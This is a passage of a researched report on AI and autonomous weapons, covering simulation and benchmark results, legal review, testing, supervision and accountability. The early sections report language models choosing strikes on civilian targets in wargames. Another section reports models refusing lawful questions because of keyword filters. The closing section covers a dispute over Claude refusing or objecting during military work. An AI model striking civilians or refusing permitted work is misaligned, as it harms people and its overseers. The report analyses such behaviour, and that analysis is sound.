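| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
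| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

In each simulation, six countries could take three actions on each of 14 turns, or 252 actions in total, so even Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target less than 2 per cent of the time. The models chose these targets even though the list described them in plain words, such as "Refugee Camp", so the strikes were not errors of recognition that better cameras could have prevented. A veto layer with a list of forbidden categories would have blocked every one of them.

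The dual-use strikes are harder to judge, because a bridge or power station can be a lawful target. The only statistically reliable difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5, and the region made little difference to that number. Expected casualties per strike rose during the simulations for all three models, which suggests that letting a model make a long series of decisions without a break could be risky.

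Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have acted more aggressively because half the actions on the list were strikes. No human officers played the same scenarios, so the results don't show whether people would have done better. The models were also acting as governments in an escalating war, which is very different from deciding whether to fire on one truck.

### Knowing the rule and applying it

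Models do much better when simply asked what the law is. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. GPT-4o, which struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations, tied for first place with 95.4 per cent.

One sample question helps explain the gap. It describes a target whose destruction would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can get full marks by recognising this rule, without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive. Johns and colleagues found that models were less reliable when they had to weigh competing values or apply proportionality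 under uncertainty.

A few models also refused to answer lawful questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered filters against violent content. No model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions. Johns and colleagues recommend adding a separate compliance checker, in effect a veto layer that can interpret text, to review a model's output and pass doubtful cases to a person.

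*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task in January and February 2026. Each model had to act as the commander and draft a plan for 136 scenarios, which were based on real conflicts since 1945 with the names removed. The scenarios contained legal problems such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. Military lawyers wrote checklists for marking the plans, and three AI models applied them. In a trial on 27 scenarios, AI models using the checklists agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time on average.

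The compliance score is the share of occasions calling for legal restraint on which the model's plan complied with the law.

| Model | Compliance score | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, small enough for a laptop | 38.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, heavily compressed | 14.5% | Not tested |

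Models that mentioned more of the relevant legal constraints also complied more often, which suggests that most violations occurred because the model overlooked a constraint. This would explain why writing out the reasoning helped, since it gave the model a chance to check whether the target was a protected site. The large commercial models mostly made subtle errors, for example about proportionality. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

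Even 92 per cent accuracy is low for a weapon. If a drone faced 20 such decisions and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81 per cent. Li and colleagues chose difficult scenarios, so an ordinary patrol would face fewer of these decisions. Developers have also released stronger models since the test, and the best would probably score higher.

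Poor information did more damage. Li and colleagues scored the military quality of each plan from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84 with complete information. Removing 40 per cent of the sentences in the scenarios reduced this to 0.74, and removing 60 per cent reduced it to 0.52. Replacing 40 per cent of the tactical information with contradictory reports had a larger effect, reducing the score to 0.48. The models tended to pick one report and treat it as true, when they should have become more cautious. This is a serious weakness in a contested region, where an enemy deliberately supplies false information.

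### A strong model far away or a weak one on board

The high-scoring models all ran in data centres, whose hardware a patrol drone cannot carry. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, or weights, which take up 794 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each still leaves about 199 gigabytes. The laptop chip on which Li and colleagues ran the small models had 16 gigabytes. Qwen3.5-4B needs only about 8 gigabytes, but the table shows how much worse it performed and how compression affected it. The other two small models in the test were older and scored even lower.

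Speed is also a problem. The small models took about 30 seconds per decision on the laptop, and compression only cut this to about 20. In 30 seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 1.5 km and a truck at 60 km/h covers 500 metres. A wounded man could surrender, pass out or pick up his rifle again before the model produced an answer.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, found in *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026) that small, specialised models are fast enough for many drone tasks but cannot handle complex decisions on a battlefield. Large general-purpose models can make complex decisions, but they are too slow for many tasks, and nobody has shown that they work reliably in changing conditions. More capable models also need heavier chips that use more power, so large, expensive drones will probably carry them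 first.

If current trends continue, GovAI expects it to take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can fit on most drones. That forecast covers only whether a drone could carry the model. The model's speed and reliability in flight would still have to improve, and the best models in data centres will have improved further by then.

General-purpose models are improving quickly at drone tasks. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* (2026) tested 15 of them on five tasks and found that newer models got progressively further. Claude Fable 5 beat the baseline on every task except "Reconstruct", where the best result was about 47 per cent of the baseline. The models did best at detecting and following objects. But drones still need a great deal of help from their pilots, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (August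 2026).

An owner who wants a general-purpose model to interpret the law must therefore choose between a capable model that the drone reaches by radio and a weaker one on board. An enemy can cut off the capable model by jamming the link, and *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. The weaker model keeps working, but it may approve a strike on a hospital. GovAI expects militaries to use both. It also warns that the best models with freely available weights, which an army can adapt and install on its own drones, come from China. American companies keep their best models' weights private and restrict some military uses.

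Engineers can divide a model between the drone and a remote computer instead of running it entirely on one or the other. *AVERY*, a 2025 design for disaster-response drones, does this with a model that handles images and text, and changes how much it compresses the data as the connection varies. In tests, it was 11.2 per cent more accurate than sending compressed images, and used about 94 per cent less energy than running the whole model on the drone. Splitting the model helps when the link is weak, but the part on the drone is useless on its own if jamming cuts the link completely.

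A safer arrangement for the patrol would let the onboard model block strikes but never approve them. Its mistakes would then mostly mean missed military opportunities, as long as commanders did not relax the other rules because they trusted it. Johns and colleagues suggest training small models solely to spot violations in a larger system's plans, and such a model might fit on a drone sooner than a more capable one. The more capable model could instead help before take-off, for instance by reading the rules of engagement and drafting checks for the veto layer, which a military lawyer would then correct. But during the flight the drone would again have only a fixed list of checks, so it would lose the main advantage of a general-purpose model.

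### What a search drone may decide alone

Cleland-Huang and colleagues, whose bicycle example showed how inconsistent a language model can be, still use one in CAIRN, their system for search-and-rescue drones. The model interprets clues, but CAIRN limits what the drones may do in response.

CAIRN keeps a probability for each of five search strategies, such as searching the area around the person's last known position, following trails or searching lakes and rivers. Suppose the area search stands at 65 per cent and the water search at 12 per cent when a drone spots a red hat in a lake, and the missing girl was wearing a red hat. The software multiplies the probability of the water search by up to 1.8, depending on how relevant and certain the clue is, and rescales all five so that they again add up to one:

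0.12 × 1.8 ÷ (0.12 × 1.8 + 0.88) ≈ 0.20

The area search falls to about 59 per cent but still leads clearly. A drone may act alone within the leading strategy but needs the operator's approval to leave it, so it responds to the hat by sending the operator a request. When several strategies are nearly equal, the drones may switch among them as long as they notify the operator.

Four other limits apply:

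- **Cost.** A drone may make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree. If a task would cost too much for its likely value, the drone saves the image and location for a person or the swarm's planner to consider.
- **Advisers.** Separate language-model "advocates" review each plan for safety, ethics and regulation. If they cannot agree, the decision goes to a person.
- **Safety envelope.** No output from the language model can override the minimum altitude, the geofence or the battery reserve.
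- **Supervision.** Operators can see the reasons for each decision and step in at any time.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in simulation with GPT-4o, using seven types of lost person, 20 clues and three locations. In the mission they describe in detail, the software dismissed a pair of spectacles, sent a drone to check a red object, and asked an operator before moving the search to a lake, where a drone found the missing girl. They report that the system behaved as expected, but give no success rate or comparison with an ordinary grid search. They set many of the probabilities by judgement and had not yet flown the complete system on real drones.

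Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning stages would take roughly two and a half to four minutes per clue. The model ran on a central computer and was planned to stay at the ground station during real flights, so jamming could cut the drones off from it. The advisers may also be less independent than they look, because language models with different instructions can still miss the same problems.

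CAIRN's design suits the unarmed patrol well. Circling for a better look at a truck uses a few minutes of fuel, much like the detour to the tree, so a drone could reasonably make that decision without a person. The same is usually true of holding fire, because the drone can reconsider. A strike cannot be undone, so under CAIRN's logic a person would always decide. If the link were down, the drone would save the images and wait.

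## Legal review and testing before deployment

The patrol drone's owner may have a legal duty to review whether it can be used lawfully before arming it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buying a finished drone counts as acquiring it, so an importer must review it too.

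Article 36 requires weapons reviews only of states that have joined the protocol. The United States has not, though it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The ICRC considers these reviews critical for every state, including those that have not joined. Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the results.

The US also has a January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) found no public evidence of an update as of November.

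### What a reviewer has to know

A lawyer reviewing a guided missile mostly needs to know how accurately it flies and what its warhead does. The person who fires it chooses the target, so questions about the target can wait until then. The armed patrol drone chooses targets itself, and its choices depend on its software, its training images and the traffic below. The ICRC therefore says that a reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain how an autonomous weapon will behave in normal or expected use.

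A reviewer might reasonably approve the drone for an evacuated stretch of front but reject it for an ordinary road. At the front, few of the alarms from the detector described earlier are for civilian vehicles, whereas on the road most of them are.

A useful approval would specify the terrain, altitude, weather, list of targets and software version it covers. If a drone were approved only for the open sea, a commander who sent it over a town would be using it in a way that nobody had reviewed.

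The ICRC thinks rigorous reviews should already lead states to impose many of the limits it wants in a treaty. But it does not think reviews are enough, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires. Two competent reviewers in different countries could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

### Updates and learning after approval

According to the ICRC, a state must carry out a new review if it modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function or effects. This includes changes that machine learning makes to how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Adding supply trucks to the patrol drone's target list clearly meets this test. Replacing its radio probably doesn't, unless the drone relies on that radio for the signal to hold fire.

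A retrained detector is harder to judge because retraining adjusts many of the model's weights at once. A detector that gets better at recognising tanks in snow may get worse at recognising tractors in mud. Nobody can find this out by reading the new weights, so the reviewer needs new test results for mud as well as snow.

Repeating the legal review for every software update would be demanding in wartime, when engineers may want to make changes every week because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. A reviewer could save time by approving some changes in advance, provided that the target list stays the same and each new version passes a set of tests. But engineers who use the same tests every week will gradually fit the software to them, so someone independent would have to keep supplying new ones.

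A weapon that keeps learning after take-off can change after its last test. Lundgren and Wood (2026) say in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such weapons almost certainly cannot go through the testing and validation that militaries require. They don't see this as an objection to autonomous weapons in general, because a weapon can select its own targets without learning in use. The patrol drone's engineers could freeze its model before each flight and retrain it on the ground.

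### Surveillance that feeds a strike

An unarmed patrol drone may still identify targets for artillery. Whether its software needs legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions depends on how one interprets "means or method of warfare".

If "means of warfare" covers only things that inflict harm, cameras and image classifiers need no legal review, any more than binoculars do. This narrow reading keeps the duty to review manageable, since an army uses thousands of tools that influence its attacks in some way, including weather forecasts. A wider reading includes software that identifies targets for gunners, because it is part of how the army fights and an error in it can kill, as a faulty fuse can. The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons does not settle the question, because it excludes tools that support human decisions.

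The narrow reading makes too much depend on which machine carries the explosive. If a gun crew fires at coordinates from the drone without seeing what is there, the drone's classifier has largely determined the target. If an analyst checks the footage first, there is less reason to treat the classifier like a weapon. In either case, the attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, and an army could hardly rely on an untested classifier for that.

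Australia's defence policy avoids the problem of definition. According to Blycha and colleagues, it requires an identifiable officer to be accountable for every function that uses AI, and the controls it requires begin with legal and policy review.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

Reviewers depend on tests, and statistics limits what a test can show. Suppose the drone has a probability p of failing in each trial, for example by labelling a civilian vehicle as military. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is

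(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate were at least 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure would be at most about 5 per cent. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the 95 per cent upper limit after a long run without failures is 3 divided by the number of trials.

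| Trials, none of them failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures per 1,000 vehicles at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 632 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A team that scored three hits out of three in Ukraine's September trials would be in the top row.

If the patrol drone fails on one vehicle in 1,000 and passes 1,000 vehicles a day, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure each day. To keep the chance of any failure in a month below 1 per cent, the rate would have to be about 1 in 3 million. Demonstrating that would take roughly nine million trials without a failure, or 17 years of continuous testing at one trial a minute. Developers therefore turn to simulation, where trials take little time or money but the simulated traffic may differ from real traffic. Article 36 does not give a maximum failure rate, and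 negotiators have removed terms on reliability from the UN text.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand video frames of the same ten tractors count as little more than ten trials. The software has to stay the same throughout as well. If the drone fails on trial 2,000 and engineers fix the fault, they have a new version and must start counting again, preferably with new images.

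### When the enemy chooses the conditions

The calculation applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose the detector always mistakes a civilian car under camouflage netting for a military vehicle, and one car in 10,000 in the test traffic has such netting. The chance that 3,000 trials include no such car is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. If none appears, the tester would report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and would be right, because the true rate in that traffic is 1 in 10,000.

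If the enemy discovers the weakness and throws nets over the parked cars in a village as cheap decoys, the drone will misclassify every one of those cars. Its software is unchanged and the tester's arithmetic was correct, but the traffic no longer resembles the traffic in the test. More trials in the original traffic would have helped only by making the tester more likely to come across a netted car.

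Performance can also drop sharply without enemy interference. Whelan and Frant (2026), in *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI*, tested whether three leading AI models took women and affected communities into account in 13 conflict scenarios. The models' score fell from 0.65 out of 1 when the prompts named those groups to 0.08 when the prompts imitated the terse reports people write in the field. A tester who used only the prompts naming those groups would have greatly overestimated the models.

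Testers can reduce the problem by reporting each condition separately, though 12 combinations of weather and terrain would need 36,000 clean trials to reach the same limit in each. They can also hire a "red team" to look for conditions that make the drone fail. A red team is much more likely than random trials to find the netting. But testers cannot use its results to estimate how often the drone fails in ordinary traffic, because it picks hard cases. An enemy with more time may also find something the red team missed. Drinkall similarly argues that benchmarks cannot fully predict how a language model will behave in real conditions.

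### What a proof can cover

Engineers can prove that software meets some requirements in every case, even when there are too many cases to test. Suppose the drone may release a weapon only if its stored position is inside the permitted area, the clock is within the permitted hours and its communications link is working. If the software stores the position as two 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible positions. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

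A formal proof covers every possible case because it is based on the structure of the program. An engineer shows that only one instruction can release the weapon, that the program can reach that instruction only after passing all three checks, and that nothing can change the results of the checks before the instruction runs. Separate software then verifies each step of the proof.

This proof covers every combination of position and time, so an enemy cannot defeat it by creating an unusual one. But the proof uses the drone's stored position and assumes it is correct. If an enemy gets the drone to accept false satellite signals, the drone may fly over the wrong country while its stored position still satisfies the rule.

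Engineers cannot prove that a detector never mistakes a civilian for a soldier, because they would need a formula for which grids of pixels show a civilian. Nobody has one, which is why engineers train detectors on examples. They can sometimes prove something narrower, such as that no change of up to 1 per cent in the brightness of each pixel would alter the label on a particular photograph. This rules out some ways of fooling the detector, but it does not cover the same person photographed from another angle. If the original label was wrong, the proof only guarantees that the detector will give the same wrong label to the slightly altered versions.

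It makes sense to prove that the drone will obey its rules about place, time and the communications link, and to test its detector. The proven rules can then keep the drone away from places where a wrong label from the detector would be most likely to kill civilians.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical readiness

Neither method gives a reviewer a scale for how difficult a situation is. Established standards offer little help, as *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) found that most of them did not address autonomy. The US military's research agency, DARPA, is trying to create a difficulty scale for autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited bids for two 12-month phases. According to The New Republic, DARPA allotted the programme $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for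 2025.

ASIMOV has to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a particular system is to handle it. Its model for this is the "technology readiness level", a scale engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature an invention is. Contractors build software that generates many scenarios and makes them progressively harder, for instance by adding enemy deception, weakening communications or changing the rules of engagement. They then run existing algorithms through the scenarios and score what the algorithms do and the intermediate steps that led to it.

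DARPA wants to measure how weapons reason about ethically complex engagements, not how well they detect objects. By the end of the second phase, a benchmark should be able to score 95 per cent of the scenarios, and its score should stay the same 95 per cent of the time when a scenario is varied slightly. A reviewer would need more than a good score, because a drone that reasons well can still hit a bus that it has misidentified.

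DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The programme builds no weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible."

DARPA does not appear to have published overall results by late 2026, and the programme's official page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, had none in January. But some of the contractors' teams have published research.

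The most relevant paper, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), breaks five ethical principles down into 135 things that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. The team then sent a simulated quadcopter to find and report military targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations that varied the number of civilians and how close they were. The paper acknowledges DARPA funding without naming the programme. The team includes Kitware, which reports having a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract (Kitware, 2024).

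The drone was good at recognising civilians, enemies and other objects, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets with bystanders nearby, even in configurations the benchmark rated as easy. A test of recognition alone would have missed this, because the drone could recognise the bystanders but failed to take them into account. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

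Their scoring method can give a drone a higher score for failing a test. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100. In their worked example, a drone that passes tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 scores 30, the lowest of the three. If it fails the easiest test, that test is dropped and the score rises to 50. A separate "confidence" figure records the failure by falling from 100 to about 67 per cent, but a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the drone that had failed.

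Other teams have worked on how to choose and assess scenarios. Saab leads an ASIMOV team with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and researchers from both wrote *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their software learns which outcomes matter to the people concerned by comparing pairs of results, then searches for scenarios that produce them. It found up to twice as many of the best test cases as other methods. The experiments covered power grids, traffic routes and a firefighting drone, but no weapons, and they used a language model in place of the people whose values were supposed to guide the search.

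In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) proposed automatically calculating the weight of each ethical concern during simulated tests. A concern that hardly varies between scenarios gets less weight. They accept that casualties would get less weight if they were high in every scenario. This makes some sense for ranking options, because a factor that is the same everywhere doesn't distinguish between them. It would be a poor way to decide whether any option is lawful, since high casualties in every scenario may be a reason to reject them all. The method leaves the final choice to a human commander, who would have to notice this problem.

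### Keeping checks in place after approval

A legal review covers the drone as it was on the day of the review. Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture as a way to keep checking it afterwards. They designed the architecture for AI systems in general, including those in business and government, and discuss defence in one section.

Under the proposal, the owner enters each system in an independent registry that links it to a legally responsible person or body. The entry is tied to a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the system's files that changes if any of them changes. Before launch, a military planner pairs paragraphs of the mission plan with rules that software can apply. An onboard component called the "legal interlock" checks every proposed action against those rules and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. If the communications link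 fails, the drone's authority lapses at limits set in the plan.

Much of this resembles a veto layer combined with Carey's map of permissions. The fingerprint is the most important addition for Article 36. If somebody loads a retrained detector without authorisation, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the drone can lose its authority to act as a result. The plan can also require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer for certain kinds of attack.

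A fingerprint shows that the software has changed, but a lawyer still has to decide whether the change matters enough to require a new review. The fingerprint cannot detect changes in the drone's surroundings, such as nets over parked cars.

The interlock's records may be as useful as its checks. For each decision, the interlock would log the version of the rules it applied, the result and a fingerprint of the data it used. The drone would send these logs back when it regained contact. If the owner also kept the images, analysts could check the decisions later, and each decision they checked would add a trial under real conditions to the evidence from the test range.

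Blycha and colleagues say that a weapon governed in this way would still need an Article 36 review, and that commanders and legal officers would still make the judgements about distinction and proportionality. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Their worked example is an imaginary search-and-rescue drone that loses its link in the mountains.

Little of the system has been tested. A version is running in simulations on a supercomputer, which compare the harm done by AI agents with and without it, but there are no results yet. Blycha and colleagues call their statements about which failures the architecture may prevent "design claims", and have not yet written the formal specification needed to prove them. They have not reported how much the interlock would delay each decision. They also say they have not fully analysed the threat of forged or suppressed records. This is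 a serious gap for an armed drone, because the military holding the records may be the one under investigation.

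## Human supervision, responsibility and the rules states are negotiating

The legal review of a patrol drone ends before take-off. After that, the last check on a strike is a person, provided that person can communicate with the drone.

### Approve, veto or recall

A supervisor may have the power to approve each strike, veto a strike the drone is about to make, or recall the drone.

| Power | Link needed | Time needed | Attention needed | If no signal arrives |
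|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Two-way, with images clear enough to judge the target | Enough to study the target before it moves | Full, for every proposed strike | The drone holds fire |
| Veto | The same, throughout the countdown | No more than the countdown allows | Full, whenever a countdown might start | The drone fires, unless it needs a working link to do so |
| Recall | One short command | Any time before release | Little, but somebody has to notice a reason | The drone carries on until its permission expires |

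If a drone needs its operator's approval to strike, her looking away for 20 seconds delays the strike, but if it will strike unless she vetoes it, the same lapse lets the strike go ahead. Designers can make the drone hold fire when its link to the operator fails, but it is much harder to make it do so when the link works and she is busy with another screen.

A recall command is only a few bytes long, so it may get through jamming that stops video. The reason for sending it often comes from a source other than the drone's video, such as a report that a ceasefire has begun or that families are using the road. Once the drone has released its weapon, a recall is useless unless the weapon can steer away or disarm itself.

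An operator's time to check each alarm shrinks quickly as the number of drones grows. The detector in the earlier example flagged about 29 vehicles in a day, of which about 20 were civilian. If all the alarms came during one six-hour patrol, an operator with one drone would get an alarm about every 12 minutes. With 50 drones, she would get one about every 15 seconds. Even on the generous assumption that she catches nine out of ten mistakes at either pace, she would miss about two wrongly flagged civilian vehicles with one drone and about 100 with 50.

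People also tend to go along with a machine that is usually right, a tendency called automation bias. In a 1999 laboratory experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out problems, the students using it missed more of them than those working without it. Some also followed its wrong advice even though other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

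The best-known military case also involved a deadline. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had concentrated on recognising threats and spent too little time on false alarms. Most of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they knew little about what else was in the air.

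The Patriot crew believed the missile was heading for them. A drone operator is in no such danger and usually has more time to decide, so the case probably overstates the pressure on someone supervising a single patrol. It is a better guide to situations where one person supervises 50 drones, or where commanders expect an answer in seconds.

An owner can measure the problem by slipping alarms it knows to be false into an operator's shift and counting how many she approves. It can then reduce the number of drones she supervises until that count is tolerable. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group, asks states to reduce automation bias, train operators and provide understandable screens. The draft sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of drones per person.

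### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Suppose the patrol drone labels a tractor as a tank and kills the farmer and his son.

**The state** is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A software fault does not excuse an unlawful strike. Compensation is harder to obtain, because the farmer's family usually has no court to go to and depends on its own government to press the claim.

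The commander may have committed a war crime if she ordered the attack with the necessary intent. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, covers intentionally attacking civilians and launching an attack in the knowledge that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. She can also be held responsible for crimes by her subordinates that she knew about, or should have known about, and did nothing to prevent or punish. This second kind of liability requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot commit one, so it covers crimes her operators commit but not what the software does alone.

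The operator has much the same responsibility as a pilot if she approves the strike while the screen shows a farmer in the tractor seat. Her responsibility is less clear if she only had a veto and did not use it, since a court would have to consider what she saw and how many seconds she had to act.

The developer is the hardest to hold legally responsible. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime is generally liable only if they acted for the purpose of making it easier to commit, so an honest engineering mistake doesn't qualify. US law also often shields contractors from civil suits if they built equipment to the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. An engineer who hid bad test results would have much less protection.

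### Whether autonomy leaves nobody to blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would cause some deaths for which nobody could fairly be blamed. The programmer could say that he warned of the weapon's limits, the commander could say that she could not predict what it would choose, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow thought that in a just war somebody must be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

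Similarly, *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the campaign group Stop Killer Robots delivered to the expert group in March, argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon.

The usual reply is that a person always makes the decision to deploy. Somebody chose the target profile, set the area and hours, and activated the drone. How convincing this reply is depends on what that person knew.

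Suppose a commander knows from the detector's test results that two in three of its alarms on this road are for civilian vehicles. If she still activates the drone with permission to strike three of the vehicles it flags, it will almost certainly hit at least one civilian vehicle. This leaves no gap in responsibility, because she knew what would happen and used the software to do it.

Suppose a commander sends a well-tested drone along an evacuated road, and it hits a tractor, killing a driver who had come back for his tools. Probably nobody has committed a crime, just as nobody would have if a careful pilot had made the same mistake, because the criminal law of war does not punish honest and reasonable errors. Autonomy did not create this gap in criminal liability, but it may lead to more such deaths if it leads to more strikes.

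The difficult cases come in between. The maker tested the detector over different terrain, the lawyer approved last month's version, the commander knew there was "some risk", and the operator had 15 seconds. Each contributed to the farmer's death, but perhaps none had the knowledge the Rome Statute requires. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute normally requires more. A court trying the Zaporizhzhia operators would face the same problem.

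This reply identifies a person behind the drone's action, but that person is not always guilty of anything. An armed force could narrow this gap by requiring one named officer to sign a form for each patrol, with the drone's expected error rate on that road written above the signature. If the drone then made the errors predicted on the form, the officer could not claim to be surprised.

### The American directive

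The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. Its central requirement is that engineers must design each weapon so that the people using it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The retired US Air Force general David Deptula quotes this requirement in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*.

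The sentence concerns how engineers design the weapon and does not require anyone to approve each strike. What counts as "appropriate" can also vary with the weapon and the setting. A commander's judgement in activating the patrol drone at ten might be enough to meet the requirement for a strike at four.

Other parts of the directive are more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this in an urgent case. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement.

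The Pentagon's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed in September 2026. By November there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 wording still appears to apply.

Deptula argues that the directive already provides the kind of limits that the UN General Assembly has called for. That is partly true for American weapons, but a policy is easier to change than a treaty. A president can order a rewrite of the directive within 90 days, and the new version could be looser or stricter.

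### A supplier that asked for two exceptions

Companies can also try to limit how a military uses their software. DW reports that in 2025 the Pentagon commissioned AI models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for exceptions for the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

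The talks failed. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, a step that can shut a supplier out of defence work. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), issued the same day, says that the negotiations had gone on for months and that the two exceptions were what they broke down over. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

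Anthropic objected to the weapons because AI was not yet dependable enough to power deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A week later, the company added that operational decisions belong to the military and that its exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas" (Anthropic).

The Department's main worry was that the software might refuse to work at a critical moment. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the later court case, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had once said a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The Department said people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

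The episode over the potential operation is awkward for Anthropic, because a supplier that objects to a particular operation comes close to making an operational decision. But a limit on use would be worthless if the supplier could never invoke it.

The Department had relied on two statutes for the designation. In August a federal court in California ruled the designation under one of them unlawful and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning harm, while the dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

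Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic has challenged the ruling. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Department has stopped using Anthropic's products.

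Contract terms look like a weak constraint after this. They can keep one company's model out of a weapon, but the buyer can go to a competitor or use a model with freely available weights. In the United States, the supplier may now also lose work with other defence contractors. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling lets the government treat a supplier's restrictions on use as a supply chain risk in themselves.

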